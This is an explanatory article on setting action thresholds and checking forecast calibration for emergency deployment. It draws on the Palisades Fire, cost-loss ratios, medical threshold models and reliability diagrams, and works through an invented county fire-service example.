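# Calibrating risk forecasts for emergency deployment when false alarms and missed events cost different amounts

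## Forecast probabilities and the decision to deploy

Emergency services do some of their work before an emergency happens. A fire department may keep the outgoing shift on duty or park engines below dry hillsides because the next day looks dangerous, and a flood authority may clear drains or evacuate people. These decisions rest on forecasts, which for rare events usually come as probabilities. Since a crew is either on duty or not, someone has to decide how high the probability must be before calling it in. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) says that in disaster relief it is generally unclear which probabilities are "worth" reacting to. The answer depends on how much a needless deployment costs compared with a missed event, and on whether events forecast at 20% actually happen about one time in five.

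The decision to deploy also depends on which event the probability describes. On 4 January 2025, three days before the Palisades Fire broke out in Los Angeles, the federal Storm Prediction Center gave a 70% chance that strong wind, dry air and warmth would coincide, according to the *Palisades Fire After-Action Review Report* (2025) by the city's fire department (LAFD). That was the chance of dangerous weather, and a fire also needs something to light it. The National Interagency Fire Center (NIFC) publishes outlooks that help managers allocate crews and aircraft across the United States. Its *Explanation of the 7-Day Significant Fire Potential Product* says that the product assesses the daily probability of a new large fire, or of significant growth in an existing one, and is not a weather forecast. A chief who read the 70% as the chance of a large fire would be using the wrong probability,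 even with the right costs for false alarms and missed events.

### Four outcomes and who pays for them

A service either deploys or does not, and the event either comes or does not, which leaves four possible outcomes.

| | Event happens | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Service deploys | Justified action | False alarm |
| Service does not deploy | Miss | Justified inaction |

Coughlan de Perez and colleagues use the same table, but call justified action "hits" and justified inaction "correct rejection". "Justified" here refers only to how the day turned out, not to whether the decision was a good one given what anyone could have known that morning.

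The costs of the four outcomes fall on different people, as the Palisades Fire shows. On the afternoon of 6 January, LAFD commanders met to plan staffing for the next day, which a fire weather forecast rated "Extreme". They hired some extra staff and moved several groups of engines, but they left many vehicles empty and decided against holding the outgoing shift over to fill every seat. Staffing every available vehicle would have taken 225 more firefighters, and 540 were eligible for recall the next morning. Until 2017, the department's rules for those vehicles on such a day read "shall staff"; that year the wording changed to "consider staffing" because money and people were short. The fire killed 12 people and destroyed 6,837 structures.

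The department pays overtime from its own budget every time it deploys, whether or not a fire starts. Residents bear most of the harm from a missed fire. Firefighters are affected in both cases. An extra shift tires them even if nothing burns, but after the understaffed start on 7 January most of them worked for more than 36 hours without rehabilitation, and LAFD concedes that exhaustion severely hindered their ability to make safe decisions. Deployment can also leave other districts uncovered, since an engine waiting below a canyon is away from its own station. LAFD, which had 420 square miles to protect, names this as a difficulty in pre-positioning. On the morning of 7 January, a fire in Hollywood drew away two of the pre-deployed groups and all the water-dropping helicopters shortly before the first call from the Palisades.

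After a false alarm, people also blame whoever ordered the action, and Coughlan de Perez and colleagues report that many employees are therefore reluctant to decide anything without certainty. In 1995 the Dutch authorities evacuated about 200,000 people from areas behind dykes, and the dykes held. When officials are right not to act, they spend nothing extra and hardly anyone notices.

Only the damage that deployment could have prevented matters to the decision, so the cost of a miss is harder to estimate than the number of burned houses suggests. LAFD's chief, Moore, said in a radio interview reported by The LA Local that the lack of pre-deployed resources "really caused us to lose the number of homes that we lost." But his department's review also describes hurricane-strength gusts, failing hydrants and grounded aircraft, so some of those homes would probably have burned regardless of staffing.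 The review is not fully reliable either. Tchekmedyian and Pringle of the *Los Angeles Times* found from internal records that officials had altered earlier drafts, removing language about the decision not to staff up fully.

### A county fire service over 1,000 days

In an invented example, a county fire service receives a severe-fire forecast on each of 1,000 days and must decide whether to bring in extra crews. Each day has a true risk of severe fire, and severe fire days happen exactly as often as those risks imply.

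| True risk | Days | Severe fire days | Other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 | 588 |
| 8% | 200 | 16 | 184 |
| 15% | 120 | 18 | 102 |
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| All days | 1,000 | 79 | 921 |

Extra crews cost $20,000 a day. Not having them on a severe fire day causes $200,000 in avoidable damage. Damage that the crews could not have prevented occurs either way, so the comparison excludes it. A justified deployment and a false alarm therefore cost $20,000 each, a miss costs $200,000, and a justified decision not to deploy costs nothing.

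In the top row, 600 days at a 2% risk bring 12 severe fires, two-thirds as many as the 30 most dangerous days. Real outlooks also have many severe fires on low-risk days. *Assessing Predictive Services' 7-Day Fire Potential Outlook* (Riley and Stonesifer, 2015) compared three years of the NIFC outlook for the Northwest and Southwest of the United States with the fires that followed. Counting each forecast area separately, forecasters issued the two lowest levels more than 13,000 times. On 318 of those occasions, or about 2%, at least one fire escaped the first crews and grew past 300 acres. A service that doesn't deploy on low-risk days will miss fires like these even if every forecast probability is accurate.

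### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the county's forecaster gives a 15% probability on 120 days, severe fires should occur on about 18 of them if the forecasts are calibrated, and the same agreement must hold for every other probability the forecaster gives. The base rate is how often the event happens overall, here 79 days in 1,000, or 7.9%. Discrimination is a forecast's ability to give higher probabilities when the event happens than when it doesn't.

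A forecaster who states a 7.9% chance of severe fire every morning is perfectly calibrated if severe fires follow on 7.9% of those mornings. But the forecast is useless for choosing which days to deploy, because it is the same every day. The chief can only deploy every day, at a cost of 20,000, or never deploy, and lose 15,800 that deployment would have saved. Someone who knew in advance which 79 days would have severe fires could deploy on only those days, at a cost of 1,580.

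*Calibeating* (2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right, while the other says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps in deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The same problem occurs in real forecasts. Walz, Knippertz and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation...*, compared ways of predicting the next day's rain in tropical Africa. The forecast that relied only on past rainfall for the time of year had excellent calibration but lacked discrimination. Calibration alone is therefore a weak requirement. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats the crudest form of calibration, in which the average forecast matches the overall frequency, as a minimal "sanity check". Failing it means a forecaster is doing something wrong, but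 a forecaster who knows very little can still pass.

A forecast can also discriminate well without being calibrated. Suppose the county's forecaster knows the true risk each day but announces half of it: 1%, 4%, 7.5%, 15% and 30%. The forecast still ranks the days correctly, so it separates dangerous days from quiet ones as well as before. But severe fires now occur twice as often as forecast, and a chief who brings in crews when the forecast reaches 10% will not do so on the 120 days when the true risk is 15% and the forecast is 7.5%.

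This second defect is easier to repair, because anyone who knows of the forecaster's habit can double the figures. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) assesses discrimination separately because processing the forecasts afterwards can, in principle, improve calibration. No such adjustment can help the forecaster who says 7.9% every day, because replacing 7.9% with another number would still give the same forecast every day.

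### Overforecasting and over-warning

Overforecasting means stating probabilities higher than the observed frequencies, and underforecasting means stating lower ones. Over-warning means acting, or raising an alert, when the true risk did not justify it, and under-warning means failing to act when it did. The first pair describes probabilities and the second describes decisions, which also depend on costs. A service can therefore deploy too often even if its forecaster does not exaggerate the risk, although people often confuse the two pairs.

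*On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) defines the best warning as the one with the lowest expected loss, calculated from the probability of each outcome and the loss assigned to each combination of warning and outcome. An early draft of the study, *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, applies two made-up loss tables to the same rain probabilities for the English county of Devon. One table is for an insured householder and the other is for a public forecaster who fears embarrassment. A red warning before a nearly dry spell carries a loss of 40 points for the householder and 70 for the forecaster. The householder's table leads to red warnings whenever the forecast points to the heaviest rain, while the forecaster's never does. The forecaster's table also gives no warning before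 25% of the heaviest falls, compared with 3% for the householder's, but these figures don't show whether the probabilities were too high or too low.

The action threshold is the forecast probability at or above which the service deploys, and how low it should be depends on the relative costs of false alarms and missed events. Suppose the forecast is perfectly calibrated and a county chief sets the threshold at 15%. Crews come in on 200 days, of which 51 bring a severe fire. The other 149 deployments are false alarms, so the false alarm ratio, the share of deployments that no event followed, is about 75%. This is easily confused with the false alarm rate, the share of the 921 quiet days on which crews came in, which is only 16%. A chief embarrassed by the false alarms could raise the threshold to 60% without changing the quality of the forecast. False alarms would fall from 149 to 12, but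 misses would rise from 28 to 61 and the total cost from 9,600 to 12,800.

A high false alarm ratio alone is not evidence of a bad forecast. NIFC marks "High Risk Days" when the chance of a large fire is, on average, about 20% or higher, and its *Changes to the National Significant Fire Potential 7-Day Product High-Risk Triggers* (2025) keeps the 20% level for the lightning and recreation alerts. If the chance on such a day is close to 20%, four in five alerts should pass without a large fire. In a British trial of rainfall alerts that Coughlan de Perez and colleagues discuss, flooding followed 9 of 36 advisories, a false alarm ratio of 75%, the same as the county's. That ratio would be a fault if the forecasters had given a 60% chance of flooding, but it is what one should expect if they had meant 25%. Mackie, in the briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses*, compares a sound warning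 to fire insurance, which nobody considers a mistake just because their house didn't burn down.

A false alarm is therefore different from over-warning, even on a single day. On a day of 15% risk, deploying the county's crews costs 20 and saves an expected 30 (15% of 200), so it is the right decision, even on the 102 such days when nothing burns. At 8% the expected saving is only 16, so deploying is over-warning, including on the 16 days when a severe fire does come. Overforecasting doesn't always lead to over-warning either. A forecaster who says 30% when the risk is 15% has overforecast badly, but a chief who acts at 10% sends the same crews either way.

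Two neighbouring fire departments in Los Angeles made different decisions under much the same weather. The city left vehicles unstaffed, while the Los Angeles County Fire Department pre-positioned three strike teams of five engines each and had 900 additional firefighters on overtime, according to FireRescue1, a trade news site. Tchekmedyian reported in the *Los Angeles Times* that the city has since changed its rule and now requires firefighters to stay on for an additional shift during red flag warnings, the weather service's alerts for dangerous fire weather. The new rule will probably lead to more deployments that aren't followed by a large fire, without any change in how forecasters issue warnings.

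Some of those deployments will not have been wasted. Riley and Stonesifer point out that crews sent ahead because of the outlook may have contained fires that would otherwise have grown, and that this may confound their comparison of forecasts with fires. If an extra crew puts out a small fire in its first half-hour, the day is recorded as having no large fire, and the deployment counts as a false alarm.

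## Setting the probability at which to act

Suppose a service can pay C for extra crews, who will prevent a loss L if the event occurs. If it deploys them, it pays C whether or not the event occurs. If it doesn't, it loses L if the event occurs and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is pL, where p is the probability of the event. Deploying has the lower expected cost when C is less than pL, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. This cost-loss ratio is the action threshold. At exactly C/L, the two choices have the same expected cost, and the service may as well act.

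In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) calculate the threshold for Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they answer his cry, so the cost (C) is $60. A wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, so the loss (L) is $600. C/L is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though many of his cries will be false alarms.

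The county fire service has the same ratio, so its threshold is also 10%. It should deploy on the days when the forecast probability is 15% or more, but not on those when it is 2% or 8%. The table compares this policy with the alternatives, assuming calibrated forecasts. Costs are in thousands of dollars.

| Policy | Days deployed | False alarms | Misses | False alarm ratio | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
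| Always deploy | 1,000 | 921 | 0 | 92.1% | 20,000 |
| Deploy at 8% or more | 400 | 333 | 12 | 83.3% | 10,400 |
| Deploy at 10% or more | 200 | 149 | 28 | 74.5% | 9,600 |
| Deploy at 30% or more | 80 | 47 | 46 | 58.8% | 10,800 |
| Deploy at 60% or more | 30 | 12 | 61 | 40.0% | 12,800 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 79 | – | 15,800 |
| Perfect foresight | 79 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1,580 |

With a 10% threshold, the crews cost 4,000 and the 28 missed fires cost 5,600. No other threshold gives a lower total. To prevent all 28 misses, the chief would have to deploy on the other 800 days as well, spending another 16,000 to save 5,600.

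Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* compares forecasts with the cheaper of always acting and never acting, because that is the best a service can do if it knows only the base rate. The county's base rate of 7.9% is below its threshold, so without a forecast it should never deploy, which would cost it 15,800. The forecast saves it 6,200, and perfect foresight would save a further 8,020.

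### From weather forecasting to medicine

In two papers from 1919 and 1922, the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström characterised users of forecasts by the ratio of the cost of protection to the value at risk (*Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting*). In 1955 the American meteorologists Jack Thompson and Glenn Brier showed that protecting whenever the probability exceeds C/L gives the lowest expense in the long run, as Carter recounts in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (1972). Glahn (2004) calls that paper and an earlier one by Thompson landmarks. Allan Murphy later used the same model to study what different kinds of forecast are worth to different users.

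A yes-or-no forecast has a built-in threshold, though the user may not know it. Carter assumes that a forecaster who has to say yes or no will predict the more likely outcome. This sets a 50% threshold for everyone, which suits only users whose C/L is one half. At that threshold, the county would deploy on just 30 days and pay 12,800. The UK Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather. Roulston and Smith consider this too high for the low cost-loss ratios common in severe weather, unless people stop responding after too many false alarms.

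Pauker and Kassirer developed a similar rule in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, express it in terms of B, the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H, the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%.

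Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, adds the option of a diagnostic test. The doctor treats when the probability of disease is high, does nothing when it is low, and orders the test only in between. A fire chief who can wait for the afternoon forecast before calling anyone in faces much the same choice.

### When the four outcomes cost different amounts

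The simple rule assumes that a deployment costs the same whether or not the event comes. In practice, crews who fight a fire all night may cost more than crews who go home at noon, while a needless evacuation may cost extra in public anger. To allow for this, let J be the cost of a justified action, F the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss and N the cost of justified inaction. The expected cost of acting is pJ + (1 − p)F, and that of not acting is pM + (1 − p)N. Acting is cheaper when

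p(M − J) > (1 − p)(F − N).

The left side is what acting saves if the event comes, multiplied by the chance that it comes. The right side is what acting wastes if the event stays away, multiplied by the chance of that. Solving for p gives the threshold:

t = (F − N) / [(F − N) + (M − J)].

This is Pauker and Kassirer's formula, with F − N as the harm and M − J as the benefit. For the county, it gives a threshold of 20/(20 + 180), or 10%, as before. The threshold rises if false alarms cost more than justified deployments, but a false alarm would have to cost almost $32,000 before the county should stop deploying on days when the forecast probability is 15%.

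Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply the formula to a model that estimates a woman's risk of ovarian cancer. They measure the harm of each outcome by the estimated percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness: 95 if doctors miss a cancer, 15 if they treat one, 5 if they operate needlessly, and 0 if they correctly decide not to operate. The threshold is 5/(5 + 80), about 6%.

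When the costs are given as a ratio, it is easy to get the threshold slightly wrong, because it also depends on the cost of a justified deployment. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and a justified deployment costs as much as a false alarm, as in the county, the threshold is 10%. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, study warnings of financial crises and count a correct warning as free, which makes the threshold one in eleven, or 9.1%. The gap grows as action becomes more expensive relative to a miss. When a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, the two thresholds are 50% and 33%.

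Crews rarely prevent all the damage. If they prevent a share e of it, a service that deploys still expects to lose p(1 − e)L on top of C, and the threshold becomes C/(eL), where eL is the loss that deploying can prevent. Suppose a severe fire in the county does $500,000 of damage and crews can prevent 40% of it, the $200,000 in the example. A chief who divided $20,000 by the full $500,000 would get a threshold of 4% instead of 10% and would also deploy on days when the probability is 8%, raising the total from 9,600 to 10,400. The same formula applies if crews prevent either all the damage or none of it, with e as the probability that they succeed.

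*Optimization of Warning Systems based on Economic Criteria* (Ambühl, 2008), a report for the Swiss weather service, uses this version of the rule to set thresholds for weather variables. For example, the best wind speed at which to act is the one where the chance of a disaster times the share of the loss that action would prevent equals C/L. This helps services whose plans refer to gusts or rainfall rather than probabilities.

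The probability must also be the chance of the event if the service does nothing. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss the medical version of this problem, in which the "disease" is the outcome that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. To avoid counting the clot twice, as both the disease and its consequence, they compare the patient's risk without treatment with a threshold equal to the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of clots it prevents. A fire service that estimates risk from days when extra crews were already on duty will underestimate it if those crews put out fires that would otherwise have become severe.

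### Why a 10% threshold does not mean 90% false alarms

The county should deploy only when the risk is at least 10%. When the risk is exactly 10%, nine in ten deployments are false alarms. At higher risks the proportion is lower, so the proportion over all deployments must be below 90%. In the county it is 74.5%, or 149 of 200.

How far the false alarm ratio falls below 1 − t, where t is the threshold, depends on how often the forecaster gives each probability. Roulston and Smith (who call the ratio the "false alarm rate") first consider a calibrated forecaster who gives every probability from 0 to 100% equally often. Forecasts above the threshold average halfway between t and 100%, so the false alarm ratio is (1 − t)/2, or 45% at a 10% threshold. For rare events they instead use an exponential curve, on which higher probabilities become steadily less common. On a curve of this kind with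 a base rate of 5%, forecasts above 10% average about 15%, so the ratio is about 85%. The same costs and threshold can therefore produce false alarm ratios of 45%, 74.5% or 85%.

A service therefore can't choose a sensible threshold by deciding what share of its deployments may be in vain. The Ugandan Red Cross had to set such a limit for its flood forecasts. If the county allowed at most half of its deployments to be in vain, it would deploy only on the 60% days and pay an extra 3,200. With a forecaster who was better at picking out dangerous days, the same limit would allow a lower threshold, even though the costs of crews and fires hadn't changed.

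### Estimating C and L

The cost of acting is usually the easier of the two to find, because overtime and fuel appear in a budget. But C should also include the extra damage expected in the districts the crews leave, which the budget doesn't show. If that damage came to $5,000 a day, the county's C would be $25,000 and its threshold 12.5%. Wynants and colleagues make the same point about hospitals with long waiting lists, where a needless referral delays treatment for a patient who needs it.

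L should include losses to everyone, not just to the service. A fire department that counted only its own budget would hardly ever deploy, because a missed fire would cost it little. Economou and colleagues call estimating these losses the most difficult and most important part of designing a warning system, and argue that an agency unable to do it has no right to issue warnings.

Deaths are the hardest part of L to value. Ambühl gives cost-loss ratios of 0.03 to 0.18 for deaths in Swiss heat, but adds that it would be cynical to interpret mortality in such terms. A service that refuses to put a value on lives still makes decisions that imply one, though the objection is understandable. Suppose the county's crews would prevent $200,000 of damage in each severe fire and save one life in every 50 such fires. Deploying on a day with an 8% chance of a severe fire costs $4,000 more than the property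 it is expected to save, and it saves an expected 0.0016 lives. A chief who leaves the crews at home on those days is treating a life as worth less than $2.5 million. A chief who has never considered the decision that way might change it after seeing the figure.

Richardson lists cost-loss ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. All are far below one half, but they cover only a handful of commercial and public decisions, none of which concerns emergency crews.

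When no one can estimate L, Richardson suggests finding the threshold by offering managers hypothetical choices. A fire chief, for example, chooses between paying for crews and taking a 5% chance of a severe fire without them. The interviewer raises the percentage until the chief can't decide between the two, and that percentage is the threshold. This method requires no dollar figures, and a chief who particularly dreads a large loss will settle on a threshold below C/L.

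Wynants and colleagues describe a simpler question, which is how many needless interventions would be acceptable to find one real case. An answer of 16 gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 16), or 6%. The right answer for the county is nine, which gives 10%. The question has to be about the lowest-risk days on which the county would still deploy, not the whole year. Over the year, the county's best policy produces 149 false alarms for 51 justified deployments, roughly three to one. A chief who saw that record and answered that three was about right would set the threshold at 25% and stop deploying on the 120 days when the forecast probability is 15%.

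The threshold people choose depends on who is asked and how. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) had groups of postgraduate students, most of them doctors, list the harms of acting needlessly and of failing to act, then divide 100 points among them. The share of points given to needless action is the threshold. For switching HIV patients to second-line drugs in a poor country, one group arrived at 24% and another at 46%, which fell to 42% when its members weighed the harms again. For treating drug-resistant tuberculosis, the groups' final thresholds were between 50% and 53%, but students' decisions about individual patients described on paper implied a threshold of 36%. Nobody knows the correct threshold, so the pilot can't establish which figure is better. Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues also used hypothetical cases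 in *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*, presenting flood and weather scenarios to county emergency managers across the United States.

Disagreement about costs matters only if it changes the service's decisions. Because the county's forecasts take only five values, any L between about $133,000 and $250,000 leads to the same 200 deployments. But suppose the finance officer puts avoidable damage at $120,000 per fire and the emergency manager puts it at $400,000. The total costs, in thousands of dollars, would be as follows.

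| Policy | If L is 120 | If L is 200 | If L is 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy at 8% or more | 9,440 | 10,400 | 12,800 |
| Deploy at 15% or more | 7,360 | 9,600 | 15,200 |
| Deploy at 30% or more | 7,120 | 10,800 | 20,000 |

The finance officer would deploy only when the forecast probability is 30% or more. Compared with deploying from 15%, that policy saves 240 if the finance officer is right and costs an extra 4,800 if the emergency manager is right. There is a good case for dropping it, and the two would then disagree only about whether to deploy on the 200 days when the forecast is 8%.

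A range like this also helps a service avoid choosing a threshold just because it is easy to remember. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* describes how medical guidelines favour round numbers and patients face extra risk when those numbers differ from the best threshold. Rounding the county's 10% up to 12% would change nothing, while rounding it to 20% would cost 1,200.

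### Thresholds set in advance and thresholds fitted to past data

Instead of deriving the threshold from estimated costs, an analyst can try many thresholds on past forecasts and keep the one that would have worked best, but the result depends on how "best" is defined. For the ovarian cancer model, Wynants and colleagues find that a threshold of 31% misclassifies the fewest patients. Counting misclassifications this way treats a missed cancer as no worse than a needless operation. The 31% threshold would miss 12% of cancers, compared with 2% at the 6% threshold they derive from the relative harms of the two errors.

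A threshold fitted to past data can be wrong even when the analyst uses the right costs. Sarlin and von Schweinitz examine this in models that estimate the probability of a financial crisis. Researchers in that field usually decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, then choose the threshold that would have minimized past losses. Sarlin and von Schweinitz compare this with setting the threshold from the costs alone, which gives 20% if a missed crisis is four times as bad as a false alarm and correct warnings cost nothing.

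Sarlin and von Schweinitz simulated datasets of 100 to 10,000 observations, used half of each to estimate the model and fit the threshold, and tested the result on the other half. With more data, the fitted thresholds moved towards the one implied by the costs, but they still varied considerably in large samples. They necessarily did better than preset thresholds on the data used to fit them. On new data the preset thresholds did better on average, but only slightly more than half the time, and the difference was mostly not statistically significant. Sarlin and von Schweinitz explain that about half the time, random variation shifts the best threshold for the new data in the same direction as it did for the old data. The fitted threshold then does slightly better than the preset one, but the rest of the time it does much worse.

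They found similar results with two published models of real crises. They re-estimated one of the models, which covered 28 countries, each quarter as new data arrived. Although the costs stayed fixed at four to one, the fitted threshold moved between about 13% and 28%. A government could have received a warning in one quarter and none in the next, even if its own economy had not changed. A fire service that refitted its threshold every year would have trouble explaining to its crews why it called them in on a 15% forecast last summer but not this summer.

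Even the county's 1,000-day record is open to this problem, because only 79 of those days have severe fires. Deploying on the 200 days with a forecast risk of 8% would save money only if more than 20 of them had severe fires, and the expected number is 16. If fires varied by chance instead of exactly matching the forecast risks, about one such record in eight would have more than 20 severe fires on those days. An analyst who fitted the threshold to one of those records would wrongly lower it to 8%.

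Preset thresholds depend more heavily than fitted ones on the probabilities being right. Sarlin and von Schweinitz warn that crises which come in clusters could easily bias a model's estimates, and their proof that the preset threshold is best in the long run assumes a correctly specified model. With the county forecaster who announces half the true risk, a chief who kept to 10% would call in crews only when the true risk was at least 20%. A threshold fitted to a long enough record would settle somewhere above 4% and no higher than 7.5%, and the crews would come in on the right 200 days even if nobody had noticed that the forecaster understates the risk.

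Fitting the threshold therefore does better when the forecasts are wrong in the same way from year to year and the record contains many events, and worse otherwise. Richardson recommends correcting the probabilities instead and leaving the threshold at C/L, which also lets users with different costs share one forecast. For a service with few severe fires on record, a threshold based on costs is the safer starting point, as long as someone checks that fires occur on about 10% of the days given a probability near 10%.

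## Checking calibration near the action threshold

Accuracy matters most for forecasts close to the action threshold, because even large errors elsewhere may not change the decision. Forecasting 12% when the risk is 8% is a small error, but if the threshold lies between them, it brings the county's crews in on days when they should have stayed at home. A check should therefore start with the forecasts just below and just above the threshold. An average over all forecasts, such as the expected calibration error (ECE), doesn't show whether the errors are near the threshold.

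### Defining the event and pairing forecasts with outcomes

The service has to define the event before anyone looks at the outcomes. The county must say how large a fire has to be to count as severe, and whether a fire that starts at 11 p.m. and spreads the next morning belongs to the first day or the second. Definitions can also change partway through a record. Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, checked eight years of American outlooks for tornadoes, hail and wind. The weather service raised the minimum size of "severe" hail from 0.75 inches to 1 inch in January 2010, so the researchers judged each forecast by the definition that applied at the time.

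The next step is to pair every forecast with its outcome, including on days when nothing happened. If forecasters update their figures during the day, the right figure to use is the one the chief has when deciding. The Storm Prediction Center issues its outlook for the current day five times, and Herman and colleagues used the 1300 UTC version throughout, which gave them 2,922 outlooks.

Forecasts on a map need interpretation before anyone can pair them with outcomes. The center's tornado outlook shows the chance of a tornado within about 25 miles of a point as contours at 2%, 5%, 10% and higher. A town between the 2% and 5% contours could have a forecast of 2% or a value between the two. Herman and colleagues tried both readings, counting the forecast as zero outside the lowest contour. They found that the reliability results depended substantially on the reading, although tornado outlooks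 consistently underforecast. An emergency manager with a threshold of 3% would have to choose a reading before checking anything else.

Records of outcomes have gaps too. Herman and colleagues relied on storm reports and assumed that no storm had occurred where none was reported. An unseen tornado over empty farmland would therefore make a correct forecast look too high.

### Drawing the reliability diagram

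A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of the event against the forecast probability. Points on the diagonal show forecasts that match the observed frequencies, points below it show overforecasting, and points above it show underforecasting. The county's forecaster uses only five probabilities, so the diagram has five points, and the chief should look first at those for 8% and 15%.

Most computer models give a slightly different probability every day, so an analyst has to group the forecasts before calculating frequencies, usually into fixed bins such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. A bin that spans the action threshold can mislead the chief. If the county used a bin from 5% to 20%, it would contain 320 days with 34 severe fires, a frequency of 10.6%. The whole bin would seem to justify deployment, even though the risk is only 8% on 200 of those days. Putting the edge of a bin at the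 threshold avoids this mistake.

Even sensible choices of bins can give unstable results. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows reliability diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The three diagrams look very different, and the one with ten bins has a sharp spike near 25% caused by a bin with few forecasts. An analyst free to choose the number of bins could make the same forecasts look better or worse.

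Their alternative is isotonic regression, which assumes only that the risk never falls as the forecast rises. The procedure starts with the observed frequency at each forecast value, from the lowest forecast to the highest. Wherever the frequency drops from one value to the next, it merges the two groups of days and uses their combined frequency, repeating until no drops remain. Suppose the county's forecaster had split the 200 days at 8% into 100 days at 7%, with 10 severe fires, and 100 days at 9%, with 6. The frequency would fall from 10% to 6%, so the procedure would merge the groups into one with 16 fires on 200 days, or 8%. Nobody has to choose the bins, so two analysts with the same data will draw the same diagram.

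Merged groups appear as flat stretches in the diagram. In one set of forecasts at Niamey, forecasts between 17% and 38% formed one flat stretch, with rain on 12.5% of days, and forecasts between 40% and 81% formed another, with rain on 48%. When a flat stretch crosses the action threshold, past outcomes don't justify treating its forecasts above the threshold differently from those below. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) treats flat stretches as a sign of unreliable forecasts when they occur because the observed frequency falls as the forecast probability rises. With 86 forecasts, though, chance alone could easily produce some.

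The diagram therefore needs uncertainty bands, and Dimitriadis and colleagues describe two kinds. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and shows how far the points would stray by chance if the forecasts were calibrated. A computer produces it by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the stated probabilities and redrawing the diagram each time. A confidence band surrounds the observed curve and gives a plausible range for the true frequency. The consistency band helps in judging the forecaster, while the confidence band is more useful to a chief, who wants to know whether the risk on a given kind of day is above or below 10%.

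### How many days the check needs

Only some of the county's 1,000 days of data have forecasts near the threshold. If the forecasts are calibrated and the days are independent, the observed frequencies should fall within the following ranges about 95% of the time.

| Forecast | Days | Expected severe fires | Range of observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 | 1% to 3% |
| 8% | 200 | 16 | 4% to 12% |
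| 15% | 120 | 18 | 9% to 21% |
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 17% to 43% |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 42% to 78% |

If another forecaster says 12% on the 200 days when the true risk is 8%, the forecast implies about 24 severe fires, but there will probably be about 16. A correct 12% forecast could also produce 16, because the share of days with severe fires would typically fall anywhere from about 7.5% to 16.5%. The check would therefore catch the error only a little more than a third of the time. Catching it four times in five would take about 470 such days, which means a record of more than 2,300 days at the county's usual mix of weather.

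Larger errors are easier to find. The forecaster who halves every risk says 7.5% on the 120 days when the true risk is 15%. That forecast implies 9 severe fires over those days, but there will typically be 18. A check on those days alone would detect the error about three times in four.

The confidence intervals are also wide. Herman and colleagues use a standard formula by Agresti and Coull. For the county, it puts the true risk between 5% and 13% on days with a forecast of 8%, and between just under 10% and 23% on days with a forecast of 15%. Both ranges include the 10% threshold, so even 1,000 days of outcomes that match the forecasts perfectly don't prove that the true risk is below the threshold in the first group or above it in the second. The chief should still follow the forecasts, because 8% and 15% are the best estimates and a wrong decision costs less the closer the true risk is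 to 10%.

All these figures are calculated as if days were independent, but fire weather comes in spells. Ten dry, windy days during one drought reveal less about a forecaster than ten spread over several years, so the true uncertainty is greater than the table shows. Dimitriadis and colleagues give the same caution about their bands. Building the bands by resampling whole weeks or seasons instead of single days partly accounts for this dependence between days. Pooling records from neighbouring counties adds data but can hide errors if one county's forecasts are too high and another's too low.

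### Judging forecasts only on the days of disasters

After a disaster, people tend to go back to the forecast for that day. If the county reviewed only its 79 severe fire days, it would find that its perfectly calibrated forecaster had given an average probability of 25%, and only 2% on 12 of those days. A forecaster who said 100% every morning would look much better in that review, but acting on those forecasts would mean deploying on all 1,000 days, at a cost of $20 million instead of $9.6 million.

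If evaluation covers only the occasions on which a catastrophe occurred, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", as Lerch and colleagues put it in a passage quoted in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022). Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. It affects calibration checks as well as scores. If a calibration diagram includes only severe fire days, the observed frequency is 100% at every forecast value, so every forecast below 100% looks too low.

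An analyst can avoid the problem by selecting days according to the forecast rather than the outcome. It is fair to examine only the days with forecasts between 5% and 20%, because those forecasts were made before anyone knew whether a severe fire would occur. The 12 days with severe fires and a 2% forecast then belong with the other 588 days forecast at 2%. Severe fires occurred on 2% of those 600 days, which matches the forecast.

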